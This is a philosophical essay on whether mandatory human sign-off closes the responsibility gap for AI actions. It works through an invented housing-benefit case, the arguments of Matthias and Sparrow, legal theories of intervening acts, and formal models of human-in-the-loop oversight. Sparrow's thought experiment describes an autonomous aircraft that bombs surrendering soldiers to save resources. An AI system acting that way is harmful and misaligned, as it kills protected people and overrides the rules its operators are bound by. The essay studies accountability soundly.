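# Whether mandatory human sign-off closes the responsibility gap for AI actions

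## Why learning systems are said to leave no one responsible

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, though no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers look for such gaps in companies, committees and governments as well as in machines. Some argue that artificial intelligence creates them because a system that learns from data can do things its makers and users neither foresaw nor could have prevented. On this view, it would be unfair to blame any of these people, and it makes little sense to blame the machine.

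A popular remedy is sign-off, a rule that an AI system's proposed action takes effect only after a named person approves it. Sign-off is one form of human oversight, which most major frameworks for governing AI treat as indispensable, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). Whether sign-off closes the responsibility gap depends on what is missing without it.

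The benefits case is an invented example in which a city council uses a system that has learned from past decisions which housing-benefit claims to stop. The council is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and sets up the approval step. The system proposes to stop one family's payments because a stranger's wages were recorded in the mother's file by mistake. An officer, who is the approver under the council's rules, approves the proposal. The payments stop and the family falls behind with the rent.

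The case for a gap is easiest to see if the system stops the payments with no officer involved. The mistake looks like somebody's fault, but everyone involved has a decent excuse. The programmers never saw the family's file, the council bought a system that did well in tests, and the clerk who mixed up two files made a small slip months earlier in another department.

### Conditions and kinds of responsibility

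Philosophers usually give two conditions for being morally responsible for an action. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what happened. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and that normally excuses him.

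Most philosophers think John's ignorance does not excuse him if it was his own fault, perhaps because he threw away the booklet that explained the equipment or walked past a sign above the button. The encyclopedia lists four things he might need to have known to be blameworthy: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what would follow from it, and that he had some other option. For consequences, the usual test is whether he could reasonably have foreseen them, which is much weaker than requiring that he did.

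Causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. A young child can cause an accident without being morally responsible for anything, and a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion may have had no reason to expect one (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*). So showing that the council's system, or the person who switched it on, caused the family's loss does little to settle who is responsible.

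"Responsible" also covers several things that can come apart:

- Blameworthiness is being a fitting target of blame or resentment for something. The clerk would be blameworthy if she mixed up the files because she could not be bothered to look.
- Answerability is being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one is at fault. The head of the benefits office may owe the family an account of the whole affair while having done nothing wrong.
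- Liability is being open to bearing the cost or penalty for a harm, whether or not one is blameworthy. If the council refunds the payments and covers the late-rent charges, it bears the cost, and nobody need have behaved badly.

The meaning of "liability" varies, and in criminal law theory it often includes liability to blame. *Answering for Crime* treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for liability. Answerability without fault is the more contested of the two ideas. Baum and colleagues defend a strict version, in which a person who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even if she took reasonable ones.

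Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that people firmly intuit and the amount that the leading theories can assign to anyone. If a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable care, there is no gap, because on reflection nobody expects a culprit. He also reports a sharper test from Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists when a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

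Under the last part of the test, the benefits case is a candidate for a responsibility gap only if a human who stopped the payments on the same evidence would have been at fault. A clerk would have been at fault, for example, if the stranger's wages came from a town two hundred miles away and anyone paying attention would have questioned them. If a careful clerk reading the same file would also have stopped the payments, and would have had a good excuse, the case fails the test. The family has then suffered an administrative accident, whether a machine or a person made the decision.

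### Control that the operating manual cannot pass on

Andreas Matthias started the debate about machines in 2004, when he asked in *The responsibility gap* who is responsible for what a learning machine does. He begins with machines that do not learn. A person is responsible, he says, only if she knows the particular facts, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives. In his account, when a manufacturer sells an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers this kind of control to the operator. The manual specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict its behavior, and she signals that she accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

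Common knowledge can take the place of a written manual. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is fully responsible, unless the candle explodes, in which case its maker is.

Matthias accepts that no one is responsible for some harms. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. In his view, no one is responsible because the technician had too little control, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

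Now suppose the vehicle can learn. After it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, so that it can steer around similar terrain later. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate, that the code was correct, and that the fatal choice depended on what the vehicle learned after landing, which was never part of the program she wrote.

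His other well-known example is a lift in a tall office building that adjusts its own settings to the traffic. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the lift should learn to wait there when idle, then unlearn this when the conference ends. If the lift leaves an executive waiting there for half an hour and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money, the manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

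A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors, so its designer must deliberately permit some. Its manual can explain how it learns and how well it tends to perform, but cannot list what it will do next month, because by then it will be following rules it had not yet formed when the manual was written. The manufacturer can therefore no longer predict what the machine will do, or give the operator the ability to predict it, as it could with earlier machines. Matthias concludes that nobody has "enough control over the machine's actions" to take on responsibility for them. He considers the reply that the manufacturer can at least quote statistics, such as that 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance, and answers that such a figure is no guarantee against errors.

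Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, and the council's system may not be one of them. It might have learned once, from old files, and not changed since. Its rules would then be fixed, but nobody could read them. Matthias notes that people can probe neural networks with test inputs but cannot look inside and see what they have stored. The system's behaviour would be hard to predict, but not impossible as it is when a machine keeps learning, because the council could run a few thousand known cases through the system and see which kinds it gets wrong.

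Matthias also relies on the claim that society cannot do without learning machines, because nothing simpler can explore planets or manage sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. The claim matters because he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, then adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Councils do have an alternative for housing benefit, since officers can decide claims from the file. A council that uses the machine anyway takes a risk it could have avoided, and those who deny the gap emphasize choices like this.

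Matthias is also somewhat loose about which kind of responsibility is missing. He says that a responsible person either can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a fitting object of resentment, gratitude, censure or praise, and for most of the paper he does not separate moral responsibility from legal liability. But his argument depends on control, and lack of control counts most clearly against blame. A lift company that did not control its lift can still pay for a missed meeting and explain why it sold a lift that learns.

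### Machines with ends of their own

Three years later, in *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It detected the surrender and bombed the soldiers anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when there is no pilot.

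Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The rules of war also depend on responsible people. A rule that soldiers must tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones has no effect unless there is somebody it applies to, and war-crimes trials need defendants. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen and that no one will be responsible for some deaths, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes this the typical result.

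The programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, those who send it into battle take on the risk. Sparrow's more important point is that an autonomous system, by definition, can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Holding the programmers responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do once they have grown up and left home.

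That leaves the officer who ordered the machine into action. Armies favour holding her responsible, and there is a good precedent for it. A commander who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow says the comparison may be close enough if "autonomous" means only that nobody can reliably predict what the weapon will do. But he thinks a truly autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, and the officer's orders influence that selection without settling it. The less her orders determine the targets, the less fair it is to hold her responsible for the deaths.

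Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because no one could punish it. People could damage it, lock it up or dock any wages it earned, but punishment requires that the punished party suffer, and in a way that others find morally compelling. If the machine turned out to be innocent, those who punished it would have to feel that they had done it a serious wrong. A machine that met these conditions would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer avoid the loss of soldiers. Sparrow doubts that such machines will ever exist.

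Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how a machine could be independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility without being responsible itself. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do. But children do not understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. This problem would remain even if a child assassin found the right victim more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow sees a region with blurred edges between things that merely play a causal part in a death and agents who are fully responsible for one. Children fall in that region, and autonomous weapons may come to do so. Holding the officer responsible for what happens there risks punishing her for acts she did not control.

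People often cite the two arguments together, though Sparrow's applies only to a much more independent machine. His aircraft acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values. Matthias's lift has none of these, but his argument still applies because its settings change in ways nobody can predict. The two seem to disagree about a machine that is merely unpredictable. Matthias would say that its operator is not responsible for harm nobody could predict, while Sparrow's artillery example suggests that whoever deploys the machine is responsible.

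The council's system sorts claims and, like the lift, has no ends of its own. Anyone who applies Sparrow's reasoning to it has to explain why the council is not in the same position as the officer who fires the gun. AI agents like those Baum and colleagues describe are a harder case because they plan, break goals into smaller ones and use tools. They do much of what Sparrow imagined, but they generally pursue goals that someone has given them, and it is not obvious that this counts as having ends of their own.

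### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow both mainly ask who could fairly be blamed. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think this question is too narrow. They distinguish four gaps with different causes, and read Matthias as describing only the gap in culpability, their word for blameworthiness.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits case |
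|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone open to fair blame, since each person has a legitimate excuse | Programmers, managers and records staff could not reasonably have foreseen this family's loss |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons and actions to others | The officer cannot tell the mother why her claim came up |
| Public accountability | A public body's account of its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it | The council cannot explain the decision to a tribunal, because a contractor keeps the workings secret |
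| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Nobody regards checking the wage records as part of the job |

Moral and public accountability are both forms of answerability, but they differ in their audience and in what follows from a bad answer. The mother may only think less of the officer, whereas a tribunal can impose consequences on the council. Active responsibility concerns what people ought to be doing before any harm occurs, so a gap in it can exist even when nothing has gone wrong.

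Unlike Matthias, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that responsibility gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before such machines by spreading a decision over so many people that no one's share amounts to much, which is known as the problem of many hands. AI makes decisions more opaque and also changes who makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes how software has taken over much of the discretion that benefits officers once had in applying rules to individual cases, leaving the choices to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into code. Citizens rarely meet those people. Some of them work for private firms, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention contractors in several American states who could not or would not disclose why their welfare systems had failed.

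A British case from 2025 shows that a public body can wrongly suspend people's payments without using a learning system. The tax authority, HMRC, wanted to find child benefit claimants who had moved abroad, so the Home Office matched travel records against HMRC's list of claimants and passed on the details of those who seemed to have left. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and suspended payments as it opened them. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Irish Republic looked like emigrants. The auditors estimated that 59 per cent of the cases HMRC investigated turned out to be eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records, while 38 per cent were confirmed as ineligible.

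The pilot had run that payroll check before any enquiry began. HMRC moved it to the end because it was short of experienced staff and judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers it used instead. Nobody senior considered how this would affect claimants. HMRC had appointed no single Senior Responsible Owner for the scheme, and staff made the key decisions at an operational level without enough scrutiny.

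HMRC took some responsibility as an institution. It accepted that its oversight had been weak, apologised and offered compensation, although by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in total to 51 people. The clearest gap was in active responsibility, because no one had the specific job of asking what moving the check would do. It is also hard to find one official who was responsible for the whole result, which is roughly the complaint that sign-off is meant to address.

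Da Silva objects to putting all four gaps under one name. Making an AI system explainable may improve public accountability and still leave nobody to blame, so closing the other gaps would not remove the mismatch that gave the problem its name. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and argues that the current concept is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones. The longer list is still useful for judging a remedy, because an officer's approval could give the family someone to question without giving them anyone to blame. A one-word answer to whether sign-off "works" would hide that difference.

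### The reply from sign-off

Requiring an officer to sign off on each decision puts a name on the record. That alone doesn't close the responsibility gap, since a council could record the name of someone who had no part in the decision. Baum and colleagues distinguish an oversight role that someone genuinely occupies from one that an organisation has "merely formally assigned", and sign-off is worth considering as an answer to the gap only when the role is genuinely occupied.

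Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight as requiring sufficient causal power, suitable access to the facts, self-control, and fitting intentions. The first two closely match the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) treats genuine moral responsibility as the reason for having a human overseer, and warns that restricting the overseer's freedom to act can undermine that responsibility, even where the restriction makes the system safer. A defender of sign-off can accept all of this and write the rule so that the approver must have real power to refuse and the means of finding out whether she should.

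Such an approver has good answers to both arguments for a gap. Matthias's operator had to predict a machine whose behaviour keeps changing, and could not. The officer does not need to predict the system, because she has one proposal about one family in front of her and nothing happens until she has dealt with it. She can check whether the mother really earns those wages without knowing how the system arrived at the proposal. Matthias considers expert supervision but sets it aside, arguing that it is impossible in a growing number of situations, either in principle or for economic reasons, but checking one mother's wages is not obviously one of those situations.

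Sparrow argues that because the machine picks the targets, it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible. If she has to approve each attack, the machine only suggests targets and she makes the choice. Sparrow concedes that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma for a time. The child soldier comparison also weakens, since it depends on the adults not making the decisions.

The reply also covers more than blame. An officer who has looked into a claim can explain to the mother, and to a tribunal, why she stopped it. Checking the wage records is now plainly someone's job, so someone has a duty to prevent the harm before anything goes wrong.

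Suppose the officer had the family's file, knew that the system sometimes worked from bad records, had time to ring the employer, and could have refused without penalty. If she approved, she is responsible for the outcome, because she was informed and had the power to refuse. The family can ask her why she did it and blame her if she has no good answer.

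## Whether an approved outcome is the approver's own action

Blaming the officer for stopping the family's payments assumes that stopping them was her own action. Her only physical act was to click a button. The system had already picked out the family and drafted the decision, and the council had bought the system and written the rules. Philosophers of action have long argued about how a person's decision must be connected to an event for the event to count as her action, and some of their odder examples apply fairly directly to approval.

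### Intentions that cause things in the right way

According to the causal theory of action, the standard account, something a person does is an intentional action if and only if a suitable mental state, such as an intention, explains it and causes it "in the right way" (Buckareff, 2025, *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*). The officer approves the proposal intentionally if her intention to approve it makes her press the button, but not if she sneezes and her hand lands on it.

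The theory needs the words "in the right way" because an intention or desire can cause the movement it is about without producing an action. Donald Davidson's example is a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him of both. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire caused this, but he did not drop the man on purpose. Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain.

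In 1979 Christopher Peacocke described a causal chain that goes wrong because it runs through someone else's decision. A neurophysiologist can read a patient's intentions from the state of the patient's brain, and on one occasion he decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry out what the patient intends. If the patient intends to raise an arm and the arm goes up, Peacocke thinks the patient has not raised it. John Bishop, who later named these chains "heteromesial" (roughly, "with another in the middle"), explained that how the arm moves is wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if his policy is always to match the patient's intentions.

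Peacocke's solution was to require that the causal chain from a person's intention to their movement not pass through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls this requirement arbitrary and cites a counterexample from Bishop, in which an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The chain runs through the assistant's intentional action, yet the patient still seems to be the one who moves. Bishop thought this case differed from Peacocke's because information about the moving arm goes back to the patient, who can correct the movement, whereas in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist. The paper replies that the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to the patient, and the arm would still be moving at the neurophysiologist's discretion. Di Nucci draws the more drastic conclusion that philosophers should stop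 trying to rescue causal theories from deviant chains and start from the intuition that control identifies agency.

The intermediary can also be a device. Buckareff imagines one that a surgeon has implanted in someone's brain and programmed to carry out the person's intentions only when they agree with the surgeon's. He thinks this device would break the chain, just as the surgeon would, because it puts its designer's intentions into effect, whereas a reliable implant that only did the work of damaged tissue would not. He also thinks that if human helpers had pledged to serve the person's goals regardless of their own wishes, they and the person would share responsibility for the result.

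All of these examples concern what happens between an intention and a bodily movement. Nobody interferes with the officer's finger, so the click is hers, and the unpaid rent is a later consequence. But the approval rule puts her between the council's aim and its result, and the examples suggest two ways to understand that position. If she really decides whether the payments stop, she resembles the neurophysiologist, and the outcome is her doing. If she approves whatever the system sends her, she is more like the assistant with the wires, whose contribution is necessary but who has no say in what the arm does.

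### From the council's aim to the missed rent

The approval chain has four links, and the intentions behind them differ.

1. The council's aim is to stop paying people who earn too much to qualify. This is a general intention, and no manager has this family in mind. Since the mother does not earn too much, stopping her payments does not carry out even the general aim.
2. The system turns the aim into a plan for one claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes software as having the intentions of its developers, managers and clients inscribed in its design. None of them intended this particular stop, though.
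3. The officer says yes.
4. The payments stop, and the family falls behind with the rent.

The third link is the only point at which anyone has occasion to form an intention about this family. Whether the officer forms one depends on what she thinks she is doing. Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe both held that one act can fit many descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. John intentionally pressed the button on the wall and unintentionally started a treadmill. The officer's click fits the descriptions "stopping this family's benefit", "clearing the queue" and "stopping the benefit of a family entitled to it".

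Nobody intended the act under the last description, because nobody knew about the mistake. If the officer read the file and concluded that the claim should end, she intentionally stopped this family's benefit. An officer who is clearing the queue is harder to classify. She can't claim she didn't know the payments would stop, since that is what the button is for, but she had no reason of her own for stopping them. If the mother asks why she did it, the officer can truthfully say only that the case was next. The mother can blame her for inattention, which is a different complaint from having judged the family wrongly.

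A change to the file would show whether the officer was judging this family's case. Suppose the wages had come from a town two hundred miles away. If she would then have refused, she was responding to the facts about this family, and the outcome carries out her judgement. If she would have approved anyway, she was just clearing the queue, regardless of what was recorded in the log.

### When a later choice takes over from earlier ones

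Lawyers face a similar problem when one person creates the conditions for a harm and another brings it about. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that the later person's act normally relieves the earlier one of criminal responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed". The later person must also intend to exploit the situation and not be acting together with the earlier one. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) traces this formula through the English courts. The House of Lords relied on it in *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where one man supplied a drug and another injected himself with it and died. The judges treated the injection as the victim's own voluntary and informed decision, which the supplier had not caused.

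Honoré defends the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. He explains that the "broken" chain is a metaphor, since nothing is physically interrupted. We explain an outcome best by pointing to something abnormal or to a deliberate act aimed at it, and we credit or blame people accordingly. Without a limit like this, a student's exam success would belong equally to her parents, teachers, doctor and whoever paid her grant, and nobody would have achievements or failures of their own.

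This helps a defender of sign-off answer Matthias, who worried that a learning machine does things no one could have predicted. If the officer's approval starts a new causal chain, it hardly matters how unpredictable the machine was beforehand. But her approval has to be free, deliberate and informed. It is not free if she would lose her job for refusing, not deliberate if she never considered the claim, and not informed if she lacked the facts that mattered.

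The records error makes the last of these the hardest to meet. Glanville Williams, whose version of the principle the judges in *Kennedy* also cited, required the later person to have full knowledge of what he is doing. An officer who doesn't know that the wages are a stranger's doesn't meet that requirement, however conscientious she is. The principle therefore fits best when the officer spots the mistake and approves anyway, which can hardly be the usual case. If she carelessly misses it, she may well be at fault, but her fault adds to that of the people before her and doesn't replace it. English courts treat negligent medical care in much the same way. Du Bois-Pedain notes that an attacker usually remains a cause of the victim's death even if bad treatment was the immediate cause, and that the doctor may be criminally negligent as well.

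The words about acting in concert also matter, because the officer is employed by the council, follows its rules and pursues its aim. Her approval could hardly relieve the council of responsibility, even if it were perfectly free, deliberate and informed. This is an objection to any council that offers the officer's signature as its own excuse, but not to sign-off as a way of closing the gap, because the gap closes once someone is responsible, whether or not anyone else is excused.

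Du Bois-Pedain doubts that the formula explains what courts do, and one of her cases involves an approval. A woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept. He survived in constant pain, was moved to Belgium, and asked for euthanasia. Belgian doctors checked that he was of sound mind, that the request was settled and that nothing could relieve his suffering, then gave the injection. At the woman's murder trial, the defence argued that the doctors' approval had broken the chain of causation. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal sent the murder charge to the jury, which convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent but not of murder. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the attack did cause the death. People want doctors to be as deliberate and informed as possible, and it would be odd if their care relieved the attacker of responsibility for the death.

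Du Bois-Pedain prefers a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The more expectable the later person's behaviour was, the stronger the connection to the earlier person, whether or not the behaviour was voluntary. Feinberg did not say exactly what "expectable" means, but Du Bois-Pedain reads it as covering both the sort of thing people generally do and anything the earlier person had special reason to expect. She also gives weight to how strongly the earlier person pushed the later one to act.

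Feinberg's test suits approvals better than an all-or-nothing formula does. If officers approve nearly everything the system proposes, and the council can see this in its own figures, the council should expect the next approval, and the outcome stays firmly connected to the council. Daily targets that make it harder for officers to refuse strengthen that connection. An officer who approves a case without proper review in a quiet week, despite having time to read it, is more responsible for the result.

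### Deciding on advice

Defenders of sign-off usually picture the approving officer as someone taking advice. She weighs the adviser's view against whatever else she knows, then decides. On this model she is responsible for the whole decision, even when she does exactly what the adviser suggested. The adviser is responsible for the quality of the advice, but software cannot bear that responsibility, so it falls to the people who supplied and deployed the software.

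The model fits an officer who reads the file, calls the employer and then stops the claim. It fits less well if she has only the proposal to go on. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, explains why using the example of Susan, a recruiter who must choose one of many candidates. If Susan reads the applications herself, her choice reflects her own values, such as diversity, team spirit and a good work ethic without workaholism, but if she follows a ranking tool without understanding how it weighs experience against education, her choice reflects values she may not hold.

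Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. In his sense, a decision is attributable to a person when it expresses her value judgements. A gap arises when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and that its user has not endorsed. For the decision to be attributable to Susan, she must have had some insight into the tool's values, not merely happen to share them. Attributability differs from blameworthiness, since she might deserve blame for relying on the tool carelessly even if the decision is not attributable to her.

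The benefits case involves a value judgement as well as a factual mistake about wages. An officer could share every value in the system and still stop the wrong family's payments, but someone or something has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a family loses its income. An officer who would have wanted to see a payslip has approved a standard of proof that isn't her own. It is also unclear whose standard it is. Zeiser describes a tool that recommends cancer treatments by predicting what other physicians would choose, which makes it hard to say what standard of good treatment its recommendations reflect. The council's system also learned from past decisions, so perhaps no one ever chose its standard of proof.

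Zeiser suggests three remedies. The council could show the officer the system's values so that she can endorse them, let her adjust them, or have the system present the evidence without recommending anything. If a screen showed her the recorded wages and the employer's address and let her choose what to do, she would make more of the decision herself, but not all of it, because someone still has to choose which data to collect and which errors to tolerate. Zeiser therefore thinks attributability comes in degrees.

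This may not apply well to officials, because families don't want a lenient officer and a strict one to reach different results on the same file. Benefits officers apply public rules, so owning a decision may only mean understanding how the rule applied and being prepared to defend it. Zeiser leaves open which decisions call for the fuller kind of ownership. *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published preprint, uses the word "attributable" differently. In its example, a recruiter is attributable because the firm can name her, but her responsibility lacks its content, which is her own evaluation of the candidates. The two works disagree more about what "attributable" means than about the recruiter's situation.

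MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that AI support weakens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences. The officer is just as responsible even if she feels less so, but feeling that way might make her less likely to ring the employer.

### Authorising a proxy

A proxy acts in someone else's name, as when a shareholder appoints a person to vote at a meeting. Whatever the proxy does within its authority counts as the act of the person who granted that authority. If approval works like this, the officer's approval makes the system's act hers, including details she never looked at. She bears a larger share of the responsibility under this model than under any other. But if the system went on to demand repayment of last year's benefit, she would not be responsible for the demand, because she authorised only the stop.

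Philosophers have developed the idea mainly for machines that talk. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr reports that Philip Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise, and that Mitchell Green and Jan Michel treat a system's statements as made on behalf of its engineers. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology.

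Löhr thinks the proxy account fails for assistants that keep learning in the home. In his example, a future assistant agrees to turn the oven on at six and doesn't. The company had told buyers that the device would make mistakes while it learned. It can't see why this mistake happened or force the device to learn. So the assistant seems to have broken a commitment that the company never made. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or admit that we have no language for what they do.

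Löhr's argument relies on a customer who accepted a period of errors when she bought the device, but the family never accepted one. If the mother receives a letter under the council's name saying that she has undeclared wages, the council has told her so, and "the software was still learning" would be a poor answer. Löhr's point is a stronger objection to making the officer the principal, because the officer understands and controls the system even less than Amazon understands and controls its assistant.

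The model is also wrong about where the authority lies. The officer can pass on only the authority the council gave her, and the council stops the benefit in its own name. The council is therefore the principal, and the officer is an employee who released its decision. She is responsible for how she did that part of her job, but stopping the benefit is the council's action.

### Contributing to someone else's act

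If the stop is the council's action, the officer may be responsible for her contribution to it, as an accomplice would be. It helps to know who is acting with whom before asking how large that contribution is.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that robots such as self-driving cars act in collaboration with people, not on their own. He compares them to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult started and supervises the robbery. He thinks responsibility for a machine's actions likewise lies with the people who initiate, supervise and manage them.

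The officer supervises, which seems to support sign-off, but the adult in the example also planned the robbery. To find the responsible person, Nyholm asks who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works. The officer can stop one proposal, but the system follows the council's preferences, managers can watch its results across thousands of claims, and the contractor knows how it works. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about gaps remain justified where several people are involved but are not obviously collaborating. Nyholm grants that such cases are hard and does not try to settle them.

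Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, denies that people and current machines collaborate at all, because doing something together takes a shared intention. On Michael Bratman's account, each party must intend that they act together, through both their intentions and compatible plans, and both must know all this. A self-driving car can take its passenger home without either of them intending that *they* drive home. Köhler concludes that the car is an instrument, even if it is also a simple kind of agent, and compares it to a police dog. Trainers have to train the dog properly and warn its users of the risks, and users have to take care that it does not hurt bystanders. On this comparison, the officer is like a constable handling a dog that somebody else trained and assigned to her. She is responsible for how she handles it, and the council is responsible for sending it out.

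If Köhler is right, the officer cannot be the system's accomplice, but she can still be the council's. People in a hierarchy can share an intention, and Köhler cites an extension of Bratman's account in which the subordinate adopts her superior's orders as part of her own plans. An officer who approves stops because that is how the council runs the scheme fits this description well. Williams held that the last person to make a free and informed choice is responsible, along with any accomplices, so he would probably have reversed the roles and called the council the officer's accomplice. That suits an officer who saw the mistake and approved the stop anyway, but it is a strained description of someone working through a queue that the council designed.

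The size of the officer's contribution depends partly on what would have happened had she refused. If the payments would have continued, her approval decided the outcome. But if the council sends refused proposals to a colleague who approves everything, the payments would have stopped anyway. In that case she did not cause the harm under the usual legal test, which counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have occurred without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample of two huntsmen who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. Each shot was enough to kill, so neither passes the test, yet each huntsman is plainly responsible. Under a rival test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the harm. The officer's approval passes this test, because the conditions that actually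 stopped the payments would not have been enough without it.

Complicity also requires that someone else has done wrong. Suppose the council knows that its wage records often end up in the wrong files and uses them anyway. An officer who also knows this and still approves the decision shares responsibility for what happens to the family. If she has no reason to suspect the problem, she has contributed innocently, and the council is responsible but she is not. If the council took every reasonable precaution, it has done nothing wrong, so she cannot be complicit. She might still be at fault for her own carelessness, but if she was careful too, both she and the council have a good excuse.

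## What the approver has the power to change

The officer had more control if refusing would have saved the family's income than if it would have changed nothing. Her approval could be required in either case. Some approval screens let an officer rewrite a proposal, while others only let her approve or refuse it.

### The approver as an oracle

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies such arrangements using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. Unlike an ordinary program, which works through its steps alone, an oracle machine sometimes pauses, writes a question on a special tape, and uses an answer from outside to continue. In the paper, the oracle is a human being and the answer is that person's judgement.

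The machine is deterministic, so only the answers it gets can change its course. Its possible runs on one file form a tree that branches wherever different answers would change what it does next. Chiodo and colleagues call a query "real" if the tree branches at that point and more than one output is still possible afterwards. If the council's system asks the officer whether the mother's wages are weekly or monthly, but will propose a stop either way, the query isn't real because both answers lead to the same output.

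The person can also answer with an emergency-stop symbol, which halts the machine with no output. Halting does not count as an output when deciding whether a query is real, which is why a plain approve-or-reject button does so poorly on that test.

They call such a button trivial monitoring, in which the machine consults a person but none of the queries is real. The system works out from the mother's file that her payments should stop and shows this to the officer. If the officer approves, the system outputs the stop, and if she rejects it, the system outputs nothing. Only one output was possible, and the file alone determined it. Mathematically, the system computes a total function, which means it has a result for every file without help from the oracle.

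In an endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query to a person and then halts, with the person's answer as its output. For example, the system could show the officer the recorded wages and let her choose whether to stop the payments, reduce them, leave them unchanged, or wait two weeks for a payslip. The system has still done all the work before her choice, including selecting the options she sees.

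An involved interaction has more than one real query, with no preset limit. The system might start by asking whether someone who lives where the mother does would plausibly work at the employer's address. The officer says no. The system then searches for people with similar names, finds the stranger, and asks whose wages these are. It may never propose a stop.

A fixed list of questions falls between the last two designs, because the machine could combine the questions into one large question at the end. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent only computationally. A person can manage twenty yes-or-no questions, but the equivalent menu would have 2²⁰ options, more than a million.

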